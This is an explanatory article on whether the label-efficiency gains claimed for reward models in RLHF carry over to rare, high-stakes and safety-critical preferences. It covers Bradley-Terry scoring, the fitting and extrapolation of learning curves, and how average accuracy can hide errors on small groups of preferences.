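# Whether data-efficient reward learning holds for rare, high-stakes and safety-critical preferences

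## Learning a reward from few comparisons, and which preferences are critical

A reward model scores an output, and the score should reflect how much people would prefer that output. Developers of language models rely on these scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train models, but it needs a great many comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect. Several research groups now claim that ten, a thousand or even several hundred thousand times fewer are enough. Their figures are averages over all kinds of request, and the preferences that people would most want a model to get right may make up a very small part of the average.

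### From comparisons to scores

The data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered its pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counts as preferred.

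Most developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r(B)-r(A))}$$

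Equal scores give a 50% chance that A is preferred. A one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

Training then consists of adjusting the model until its predictions fit the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

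$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, and 3.05 when it trails by three. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have almost no effect on the model, while pairs it confidently misranks have a large effect.

Most of the network that computes the score comes from a pretrained language model, called the base model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a scalar head, usually a single linear layer that reads the model's last internal state after the whole prompt and response have gone in, and outputs one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from NVIDIA, describes a typical setup. The developers added a linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, and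 trained it for one pass through the human preference pairs. They tried longer training and got worse results.

The head has a few thousand weights, while the base model has billions. Training usually adjusts both, but the head's initial input is the pretrained representation, a set of features learned before anyone supplied a label. If one of those features already separates sound medical advice from dangerous advice, a handful of labels may be enough to identify it. If none does, training has to create one, which should take many more labels.

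Once trained, the reward model scores responses in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, normally with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Rejection sampling is a simpler method in which developers generate several responses to each prompt and fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling applies the same selection when a user asks a question, without changing the language model. All of these uses involve far more responses than people could read, so a systematic error in the scores for one kind of request will recur wherever that kind of request comes up.

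### How much a label buys

Researchers usually test a reward model by its reward accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. A learning curve plots performance against the number of training labels. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, so each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points.

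A data-efficiency gain compares two such curves by dividing the number of labels a baseline method needs by the number the new method needs to reach the same performance. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a baseline that had used 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. They also project a 1,000-fold gain, in which one million labels would match the baseline's performance with one billion. They measured performance by how often the finished language model's answers beat those of the model it started from, so the gain reflects the whole training procedure and does not measure reward accuracy.

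When accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of labels, a modest difference in accuracy can correspond to a very large multiple in data efficiency. If a baseline gains three points with every tenfold increase in labels, and a new method always scores six points higher, the new method has a data-efficiency gain of 100. This result can be correctly described as "six points better" or "a hundred times more efficient", but the two descriptions leave rather different impressions.

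### Why labels are scarce

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Labels also become less useful over time, because they work best when the responses come from the current family of models, and a new family writes differently. Costs are particularly high where few people can judge the answers, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for collecting preference data, singles out expert fields and "low-resource" domains.

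*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two further difficulties with safety labels at OpenAI: the guidelines are hard to convey to annotators, and labels can become outdated whenever the guidelines change. In one of the paper's experiments, some annotators who ranked responses to people talking about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Fixing this kind of mistake often means paying for new labels.

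People also disagree. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that its training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. In Bai and colleagues' project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Experts disagree too. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. This noise raises the number of labels needed for training and limits a reward model's measurable accuracy. If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate, 72.6% agreement implies that each is wrong on about 16% of pairs, so even a perfect reward model would match their labels only about 84% of the time.

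Developers can use fewer labels in three main ways. They can choose pairs actively, sending people the comparisons from which the model should learn most, as Asghari and colleagues do. They can start from a better pretrained model. Bai and colleagues trained base models of seven sizes on the same comparisons, and the larger ones were generally more accurate. Or they can write the preferences down as explicit rules for a language model to apply. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* and reach the most extreme multiple, about 370,000, by comparing the 26 million preference pairs used for a conventional reward model with the 70 pairs from which they derived their rules.

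### Rare, high-stakes and safety-critical

Discussions of the most important preferences often conflate three properties. A preference is rare if the situations it applies to seldom come up, high-stakes if an error has serious consequences, and safety-critical if it is about preventing harm. A preference with any of these properties is critical, and the rest, which make up most training and test data, are ordinary.

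Games and role-play account for only 0.4% of messages to ChatGPT, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A preference between two ways of narrating a fantasy adventure is therefore rare, but a reward model that gets it wrong only makes the game slightly duller.

Programming makes up 4.2% of messages in the same account, about ten times as much, and some programming errors are very expensive, such as a database command that irreversibly deletes a firm's customer records. The preference for the correct command is high-stakes, even though it is a matter of competence and people wouldn't normally call it a safety preference. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses "high-stakes" more strictly, for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

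Safety preferences are not necessarily rare or high-stakes. The first batch of data from Bai and colleagues held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, so nearly half of it concerned safety. In some of the harmlessness conversations, people were trying to make the model use toxic language, and one rude sentence does little damage to a person who was trying to elicit it. Rarity can also differ between training data and ordinary use. Anthropic asked people to produce harmful conversations, which made them common in training no matter how rarely ordinary users start them.

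Conversations about suicide have all three properties. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that such rare events are hard to detect, and that small changes in method can shift the estimates considerably.

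Of the three properties, the stakes are the hardest to recover from preference pairs. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two cases. In the first, the only difference between the responses is that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so under the Bradley-Terry formula both pairs should have about the same difference in score.

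Whitfill and Slocum prove that an algorithm that sees only people's choices between responses cannot always find the best model. Two developers could agree on every comparison and still disagree about which improvements matter most, and so about which model is best overall. Because their labels would be identical, the algorithm would return the same model to both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them. To capture the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response, on more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information the choices lack, but weaker evidence that they track real stakes, since nobody actually paid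 and the test used the same kind of answer as the training.

Some projects record how strongly a labeller preferred one response, but then drop the information. Bai and colleagues, for example, discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

### The arithmetic of averages

Reward accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, which has consequences for small groups of pairs. Take a test set in which 2% of pairs are safety-critical, and a reward model that is right on 90% of the other pairs but on only 50% of the safety pairs, no better than a coin. Its overall accuracy is

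$$0.98 \times 90\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 89.2\%$$

Now suppose someone fixes the weakness completely, raising accuracy on the safety pairs to 95%. Total accuracy rises by 0.9 points to 90.1%. Improving accuracy on the ordinary pairs from 90% to 90.9% would have raised the total by the same amount. If safety pairs were as rare as OpenAI reports messages with signs of suicidal thoughts to be, the same fix would raise the total by about 0.02 points.

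This difficulty also applies to data-efficiency gains. If a new method reaches the same 89.2% accuracy with a tenth of the labels, its data-efficiency gain is 10, whether it is right on 95% of the safety pairs and 89.1% of the rest or on 10% of the safety pairs and 90.8% of the rest.

The average is the right thing to measure for some purposes. The essay *Low-stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period long enough to collect more data and retrain it. A preference about fantasy narration is low-stakes in this sense, unlike one about how to advise a suicidal person. For high-stakes settings, Ziegler and colleagues use separate measures for average performance and catastrophic failures.

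So a large gain in average accuracy doesn't show whether low-data methods also learn critical preferences from fewer labels, for which of the three properties they do, or how much of the accuracy came from the labels. The judge that Xie and colleagues give rules to is a pretrained language model, which could already compare two responses before it saw any of the 70 pairs. If most of the accuracy came from pretraining, success with few labels on a critical preference will depend largely on whether pretraining covered that preference.

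## How learning curves are fitted and extrapolated

Researchers often haven't trained the baseline on enough labels to match a new method's performance, so they fit a formula to the measured part of the baseline's learning curve and extrapolate. The estimated data-efficiency gain then depends on which formula they chose, how they fitted it and how far they extrapolated.

### The usual formulas

Most formulas describe the error, which for a reward model is one minus its reward accuracy. If n is the number of training labels, the power law with an offset is

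$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

the exponential is

$$E(n) = a\,\exp(-bn) + c$$

and the log-linear curve is

$$E(n) = d - a\log n$$

In the power law and the exponential, c is the error that remains with unlimited labels, so the ceiling is 1 − c. More labels can remove the rest of the error. Under a power law, each doubling of the labels removes the same fraction of this removable error, 29% if b is 0.5. An exponential falls much faster because each fixed number of extra labels removes the same fraction. If the first 1,000 labels halve the removable error, 10,000 cut it to about a thousandth. Under a log-linear curve, each doubling reduces the error by the same number of percentage points, which is roughly what Bai and colleagues saw in their reward models.

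A log-linear curve must eventually stop fitting the data. Viering and Loog's 2021 review, *The Shape of Learning Curves*, calls the form suspect because it has no limit, while most performance measures do. For example, if a reward model is 70% accurate with 10,000 labels and gains three percentage points with every tenfold increase in labels, the formula predicts that it will pass 84% at about 460 million labels and keep rising. But 84% is the most that even a perfect model could score against labels as noisy as those for InstructGPT.

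The exponent b has a large effect on data-efficiency gains. If two methods follow power laws with the same b and c, the gain is the same at every accuracy:

$$\frac{n_{\text{baseline}}}{n_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b}$$

Viering and Loog cite a study of neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in which b ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. A new method that cuts the removable error by 20% at any given number of labels has a gain of 1.9 if b is 0.35, and of 24 if b is 0.07.

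### From chance to plateau

Real learning curves rarely follow one formula throughout. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (Partin, Brettin and colleagues, 2020) describes three regimes. With very little data, a model does hardly better than guessing and the curve is almost flat. With more data, the curve follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Finally, the curve levels off as performance approaches its ceiling. A reward model built on a good base model may start well above chance.

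Their paper also gives a complete fitting procedure. The paper's models predict how cancer cells respond to drugs, but the steps would be much the same for a reward model.

Fitting a learning curve starts with choosing the training sizes. Researchers often space them evenly on a logarithmic scale, for example by doubling from 500 to 32,000 labels, because equal increments in the number of labels would put most of the points where the curve changes least. Partin and colleagues nested their training sets so that each contained the one before it, as in a project that keeps adding data.

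Each training-set size needs several training runs, since a single set of 500 pairs may be unusually informative or unusually poor. Partin and colleagues shuffled and split their data 20 times. For most curves, they trained a model at each of ten sizes on every split, or 200 models per curve, and took the median error at each size.

Ideally, researchers also retune settings such as the learning rate at every size, because the best values can change with the amount of data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show how much tuning can matter. They trained small language models with many settings and fitted a curve to the best results at each model size. They could see no regular curve with 4 or 16 settings per size, and got an accurate one only with 256. In a comparison of two reward-learning methods, a badly tuned baseline will seem to need more labels than it really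 does.

The fit must then exclude points near chance, because the power law does not describe them. Partin and colleagues identified these points by eye, and this judgement can change the slope. They weighted each remaining point in proportion to its number of training examples, giving the point with the most examples a weight of 1.

A computer then searches for the values of a, b and c that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the curve and the points. Some researchers take logarithms and fit a straight line instead. This is simpler, but it leaves out the offset c and minimises proportional errors rather than absolute ones, so it can give different parameters for the same data.

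Finally, a fitted curve needs to be tested on training sizes larger than any used to fit it. Viering and Loog point out that curve fitting can overfit like any other kind of learning, and they recommend dividing the curve's points into training and test sets. Partin and colleagues skipped this step. Their curves matched the fitted points with an R² above 0.99, and they forecast that one model would need 18.9 times as much data, or 12.8 million samples, to reduce its error by a tenth. The close match supports the curve within the measured range but is weak evidence for a forecast so far outside it.

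Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*. They fine-tuned pretrained image models on 16 classification datasets, fitted curves to results with one to five images per class for most of them, and compared the forecasts with results on 10% to 100% of the full data. The power law often did badly. The error of these models falls slowly at first and only later follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a line fitted to the early results underestimates later progress. In one example, the power law overestimated the data needed to reach a target by a factor of 12. If a study of reward models overestimated its baseline's data needs by the same factor, it would overstate the data-efficiency gain twelvefold.

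Jain and colleagues reduced the forecasting error by 37% on average by using a formula with a curved early section. In one example, the new formula overestimated the data needed by a factor of 1.9. The factor fell to 1.2 when they also used the fit's uncertainty to limit how far they extrapolated, collected more data and fitted again.

### Why small samples leave the ceiling open

Suppose a reward model is wrong on 40% of held-out pairs after training on 1,000 labels, and on 30% after training on 16,000. Both of these power laws pass through the two points:

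$$E(n) = 0.05 + 0.35\,(n/1000)^{-0.1214}$$

$$E(n) = 0.20 + 0.20\,(n/1000)^{-0.25}$$

They have very different ceilings, at 95% and 80% accuracy.

| Labels | Error if the ceiling is 95% | Error if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4,000 | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 million | 20.1% | 23.6% |
| 1 billion | 11.5% | 20.6% |

Between 1,000 and 16,000 labels, the curves differ by at most about 0.4 points. Chance typically shifts the measured error by about one point on a test set of 2,000 pairs, too much to determine which curve is right. Yet the estimated data-efficiency gain depends heavily on which curve is used. If a new method reaches 80% accuracy with 10,000 labels, a baseline with the higher ceiling needs about 1.1 million to match it, a roughly 110-fold gain, while a baseline with the lower ceiling never reaches 80%, which makes the gain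 infinite.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. They fitted curves to several independent samples of training runs, all at the same four small model sizes. The curves were similar near the data. Far beyond it, their forecasts depended on the estimated irreducible error, the equivalent of c, which varied widely from sample to sample. The estimate becomes reliable only once the curve has begun to level off.

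The assumption made about irreducible error can even decide which of two methods looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation layers, the parts of a network that rescale its internal signals. Their extrapolated curves showed one design, post-norm, overtaking the other at sizes beyond any they had tested if each design had its own irreducible error, but staying behind if both shared the same one.

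More data would help little unless some of it came from larger sizes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast range with the logarithm of the distance from the measured range, and that estimating the floor as well widens it further. The paper recommends using repeated seeds and held-out sizes to test whether a curve predicts anything beyond the runs it was fitted to.

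Extrapolation works over moderate distances. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a language model trained with eight times as much compute as any run used in the fit, and its loss was on or slightly below the predicted curve. *Skaling* (2026) tested several formulas on 112 high-compute training runs after fitting them only to runs that used less compute. The best formula had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter that of the widely used Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula's overall average understates its error on runs with a near-optimal balance of model size and data, where it did worst, with an error of about 3.5%.

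These experiments varied model size and computation as well as data, and they measured loss on ordinary text, so they are only indirect evidence about preference labels. Even so, an eightfold extrapolation is much smaller than Asghari and colleagues' thousandfold projection.

### How often curves misbehave

Viering and Loog found no formula that fits learning curves best in every setting. In several of the studies they review, the power law with an offset fitted best. One of these studies, on decision trees and logistic regression, found that it also extrapolated best overall. Another covered machine translation in 30 settings. But in a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, the exponential had the lowest error on 64 and the power law with an offset on only 13. That study tested only how well the formulas fitted points already measured, so it shows little about which extrapolates best.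 Many papers on deep neural networks report power laws without trying alternatives.

Learning curves can also cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and the trees better on large ones. When two curves cross, the data-efficiency gain changes with the target accuracy and falls below one beyond the crossing, so a gain measured at a modest accuracy may not exist at a high one.

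All the formulas above assume that a curve is monotone, meaning more data never makes the model worse, and convex, meaning returns diminish. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) checked both assumptions on 72 curated classification datasets in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves. They trained many standard learning methods at closely spaced training-set sizes, repeated each measurement 25 times, and counted a violation only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

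They found that 14.3% of the curves violated monotonicity or convexity. 11.1% were non-monotone, 10.3% were non-convex, and many were both. In 7.1% of curves the error rose and had not recovered by the largest training size, and in 4.4% it rose and then fell again. The share of curves with violations varied by method, from 1.5% for decision trees to 27.9% for a simple neural network and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all the input variables on a common scale lowered the overall share to 11.2% and removed most of the neural network's violations. The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones.

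Yan and colleagues used tabular data and the methods' default settings, so their percentages may not carry over to reward models built on language models. However, some of their curves improved abruptly, and a large reward model called WorldPM also showed a late drop in loss that no smooth curve through its earlier results would have predicted.

The choice of performance measure also matters, because a smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in accuracy on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language-model tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy or showed no trend. A test of common-sense questions showed a clean trend in one research group's set-up and a non-monotone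 trend in another's. Successfully extrapolating one reward model's accuracy on one test set is therefore limited evidence that extrapolation will work on a different test set, such as one made up of safety preferences.

### What an average curve can hide

Even a perfect forecast of average accuracy can miss the errors that matter most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that a model whose average performance improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically on rare safety-critical cases. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) similarly argues that a model that improves on average may serve some communities of users poorly, and that these communities may also disagree with how improvement is measured.

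A small group counts for little in the average, and it may also have few training labels, which would put it much earlier on its own learning curve.

Suppose there are two groups of preferences, ordinary and rare, and rare pairs make up 2% of both the training and the test data. The groups are equally hard to learn, and labels from one do nothing for the other. If m is the number of labels from a group itself, the error on that group is

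$$E(m) = 0.05 + 0.45\,(1 + m/100)^{-0.5}$$

With no labels the error is 50%, the same as guessing, and with unlimited labels it is 5%. Out of 10,000 labels, 9,800 are ordinary and 200 are rare.

| Total labels | Error on ordinary pairs | Error on rare pairs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.7% | 46.1% | 19.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 31.0% | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 6.4% | 14.8% | 6.6% |
| 490,000 | 5.6% | 9.5% | 5.7% |

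With 10,000 labels, the model is wrong on nearly a third of rare pairs, while its overall error is only 10%. Reducing the error on rare pairs to the 9.5% already reached on ordinary pairs would take 9,800 rare labels, and therefore 490,000 labels in all. The overall curve doesn't show this problem, because at every dataset size it stays within 0.7 percentage points of the curve for a model with no rare group.

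Suppose a new method learns ordinary pairs ten times as efficiently as the baseline but learns rare pairs no more efficiently. With 1,000 labels, its overall error is about 10.3%. The baseline needs about 8,800 labels to match that, so the measured efficiency gain is 8.8-fold. But at this same overall error, the baseline is wrong on 32% of rare pairs, while the new method is wrong on 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

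Raising the share of rare pairs in the 10,000 training labels from 2% to 6% would cut error on those pairs from 31% to 22%. Error on ordinary pairs would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, and overall error would fall slightly. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that if groups differ only in how common they are, the training mix that minimises average error gives small groups at least their natural share.

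Their proof assumes that every group already has a reasonable number of labels, and the advice reverses when there are very few. In the two-group example, the mix that minimises average error contains no rare pairs until the total passes about 1,200. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) finds the same pattern in a different model, with four situations that occur 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. The best set of five training examples leaves out the rarest situation, while the best set of ten gives it nearly 14%. A developer who wants the highest average accuracy from a few hundred labels therefore has a reason to ignore rare preferences, however serious an error on them would be.

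### When one group's labels help another

The example assumes that ordinary labels teach the model nothing about rare pairs, which is probably too pessimistic. Both kinds of label can teach a reward model to recognise a false statement or an unanswered question. Rolf and colleagues represent this with a formula in which a group's error has one part that shrinks with its own labels, one that shrinks with everyone's labels and one that never shrinks. If s is the share of the removable error that any label can reduce, and n is the total number of labels, the example becomes

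$$E(m,n) = 0.05 + 0.45\left[(1-s)(1+m/100)^{-0.5} + s\,(1+n/100)^{-0.5}\right]$$

| Share that any label can reduce (s) | Error on rare pairs with 10,000 labels | Total labels for 9.5% error on rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 490,000 |
| 50% | 20.2% | 157,000 |
| 80% | 13.8% | 45,000 |
| 100% | 9.5% | 9,800 |

Error on ordinary pairs is about 9.5% in every row, so overall accuracy is almost no help in estimating s. Estimating s requires measurements on the rare group, with the numbers of rare and ordinary labels varied separately.

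Rolf and colleagues made such measurements on five datasets, and the results differed widely. When a model had to tell whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land, training on pictures of vehicles barely improved its accuracy on animals, and vice versa. In predicting ratings from book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the same genre. For skin-cancer images, judging by the fitted curves, images of older patients seemed to improve performance on younger patients, but not the reverse.

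The estimates were also unstable when the researchers had little data. In one experiment, they drew 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, fitted the formula, and used it to choose the best mix for 40,000 new reviews. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

Each term in the formula falls or stays level as labels accumulate, so the formula cannot represent cases where ordinary labels make a model worse on rare pairs. This could happen if most labels reward doing what the user asks and a few reward refusing. The rare group would then need even more labels than the no-transfer example suggests.

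### Power laws from ever rarer situations

Rare cases may also be the reason that learning curves follow power laws in the first place. Novikov considers a learner that meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. If situation k occurs with probability p_k, the chance that it has not appeared among n examples is (1 − p_k)^n, and the expected error is

$$E(n) = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^n$$

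When there are K equally common situations, this is approximately exp(−n/K), an exponential curve. But suppose a few situations are common and a great many are rare, with the k-th most common occurring in proportion to k^−(1+β), where β is a positive number. After n examples, the learner has met most of the situations more common than one in n and few of the rarer ones, so the remaining error is roughly the total probability of everything rarer than one in n. The rank at which that happens grows as n^(1/(1+β)), and the total probability beyond rank k shrinks as k^−β. Together these give

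$$E(n) \propto n^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is 1, the exponent is 0.5, as in the two-group example.

On this account, the average curve declines smoothly because the learner masters progressively rarer situations, and the remaining error is concentrated in those it has not yet mastered. After 10,000 examples, it has almost certainly mastered a situation that occurs once in 1,000 cases. There is a 37% chance that it has not mastered one that occurs once in 10,000 cases, and a 90% chance for one that occurs once in 100,000. Even a category as rare as conversations about suicide includes many distinct situations, each much rarer than the category as a whole.

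The model leaves out generalisation, as Novikov acknowledges. Its learner learns nothing about one situation from mastering another, whereas a reward model inherits a great deal from its base model and may correctly handle a situation that none of its labels cover. Power laws also have other explanations. Novikov shows that a mixture of fast and slow learning processes produces a curve of the same shape. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponents for language models trained on two text collections from two statistical properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between words weakens with distance, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict as the context grows. A power law in average accuracy is therefore compatible with errors being concentrated in rare situations or spread evenly.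 Researchers have to measure the rare situations separately to find out which is the case.

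## Experiments that measure average accuracy as labels increase

The usual baseline for low-data methods is the learning curve of a reward model trained on randomly drawn preference pairs and tested on held-out pairs from the same source. These curves vary widely between datasets, and early ones suggested that accuracy on safety preferences might not improve with more labels the way it does for other preferences.

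### About one point per doubling

In 2022, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data. If P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of training comparisons,

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.015\,\log(D/80{,}000) + 0.007\,\log(P/10^{11})$$

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons should therefore be right about 72% of the time. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in this field, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and making the model ten times larger adds 1.6 points, about as much as tripling the data.

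Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% through data alone would take about 207 times as many comparisons, or 16.6 million. On this curve, a new method with an eight-point lead would be about 200 times as data-efficient as the baseline. But nearly all of the baseline's 16.6 million comparisons are extrapolated, since Bai and colleagues had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons when they ran these experiments.

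Each curve also came from a single training run. The models passed through the data once, so their accuracy partway through served as the result for a smaller dataset. This saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary with a different sample of comparisons.

Scaling was less predictable when the data included red-teaming conversations, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because these conversations come from a distinct distribution. Trends were more consistent with the red-teaming data alone, or the other data alone, than with the mixture. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so training on labels for one group of preferences can reduce accuracy on another.

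The mixture contained about twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones. Giving each harmlessness comparison two or three times its normal weight raised the mean of the helpfulness and harmlessness accuracies. Larger models were less sensitive to this weighting. When the weight on harmlessness rose from one to ten, the error rate on helpfulness went up by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore be milder in current reward models, many of which have billions of parameters.

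### Steeper curves for safety data

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs by training reward models on growing portions of each. They started from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. HH-RLHF is the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. UltraFeedback has responses and rankings generated by language models, LMSYS has votes from a public chatbot comparison site, and SafeRLHF is about safety.

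The larger models gained less from each doubling of the labels on all four datasets, perhaps because a larger base model has already learned more of the information in the labels. Bai and colleagues' formula instead gives every model size the same gain.

SafeRLHF had the largest average gain per doubling for every model, between 2.4% and 4.7%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 1.1% for a dataset of text summaries, close to Bai and colleagues' figure for helpfulness. If these are percentage points and the gains stay constant, the difference in slope has large consequences:

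| Gain per doubling | Labels needed to gain 8 points | Accuracy lost with a tenth of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 points (helpfulness, Bai and colleagues) | 207 times as many | 3.5 points |
| 2.4 points (SafeRLHF, lowest) | 10 times as many | 8.0 points |
| 4.7 points (SafeRLHF, highest) | 3.3 times as many | 15.6 points |

An eight-point improvement in accuracy would count as a 200-fold gain in label efficiency on the helpfulness curve, but only a 3- to 10-fold gain on SafeRLHF. An efficiency gain measured on ordinary preferences therefore may not hold for safety preferences, even if a new method improves accuracy equally on both. A developer who used a tenth as many labels because the helpfulness curve looked flat could also lose a lot of accuracy on safety.

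SafeRLHF is only one safety dataset, and its curve may be steep because the dataset is small. Shen and colleagues found that SafeRLHF needed at least half its pairs to reach 95% of its final accuracy, while HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25%. But that is at least 15,000 of SafeRLHF's 30,000 pairs and 14,000 to 35,000 of HH-RLHF's 140,000, so the numbers of pairs were similar. Shen and colleagues reply that LMSYS is about as small as SafeRLHF and its curve flattened sooner, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. SafeRLHF also consists entirely of safety pairs, so the result doesn't cover safety preferences that are rare in the training data.

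The same paper reports some encouraging evidence for low-data methods from RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. More data from the same dataset brought little benefit on most of these tasks and sometimes made performance worse. The subject of the data mattered more. SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every training size, and 10,000 of its pairs outperformed 140,000 from the more general HH-RLHF. But accuracy on SafeRLHF's own held-out pairs was still rising as training data increased, so RewardBench may contain easier cases.

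### Later curves

The most systematic recent curve comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models on them. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the large model scored its choice.

The best achievable score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this formula, returns diminish slightly faster than under a log-linear curve. Doubling from 150,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as doubling from 600. The two curves fit the data almost equally well. For the smallest model, the square-root form had an R² of 0.992 and the plain logarithm 0.990, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better.

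Aouad and colleagues also derive the square-root form mathematically. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so in their model a system that knows nothing else about quality can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the average improvement over a random choice is at most

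$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

Under these assumptions, the limit applies to every learning algorithm, however efficient. Fewer of the labelled responses are likely to be relevant to a rare kind of request, which would make p smaller. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.9σ if every response is relevant and 2.5σ if one in 10,000 is. A real reward model can exceed the limit because its base model does contain some information about quality before training on any labels.

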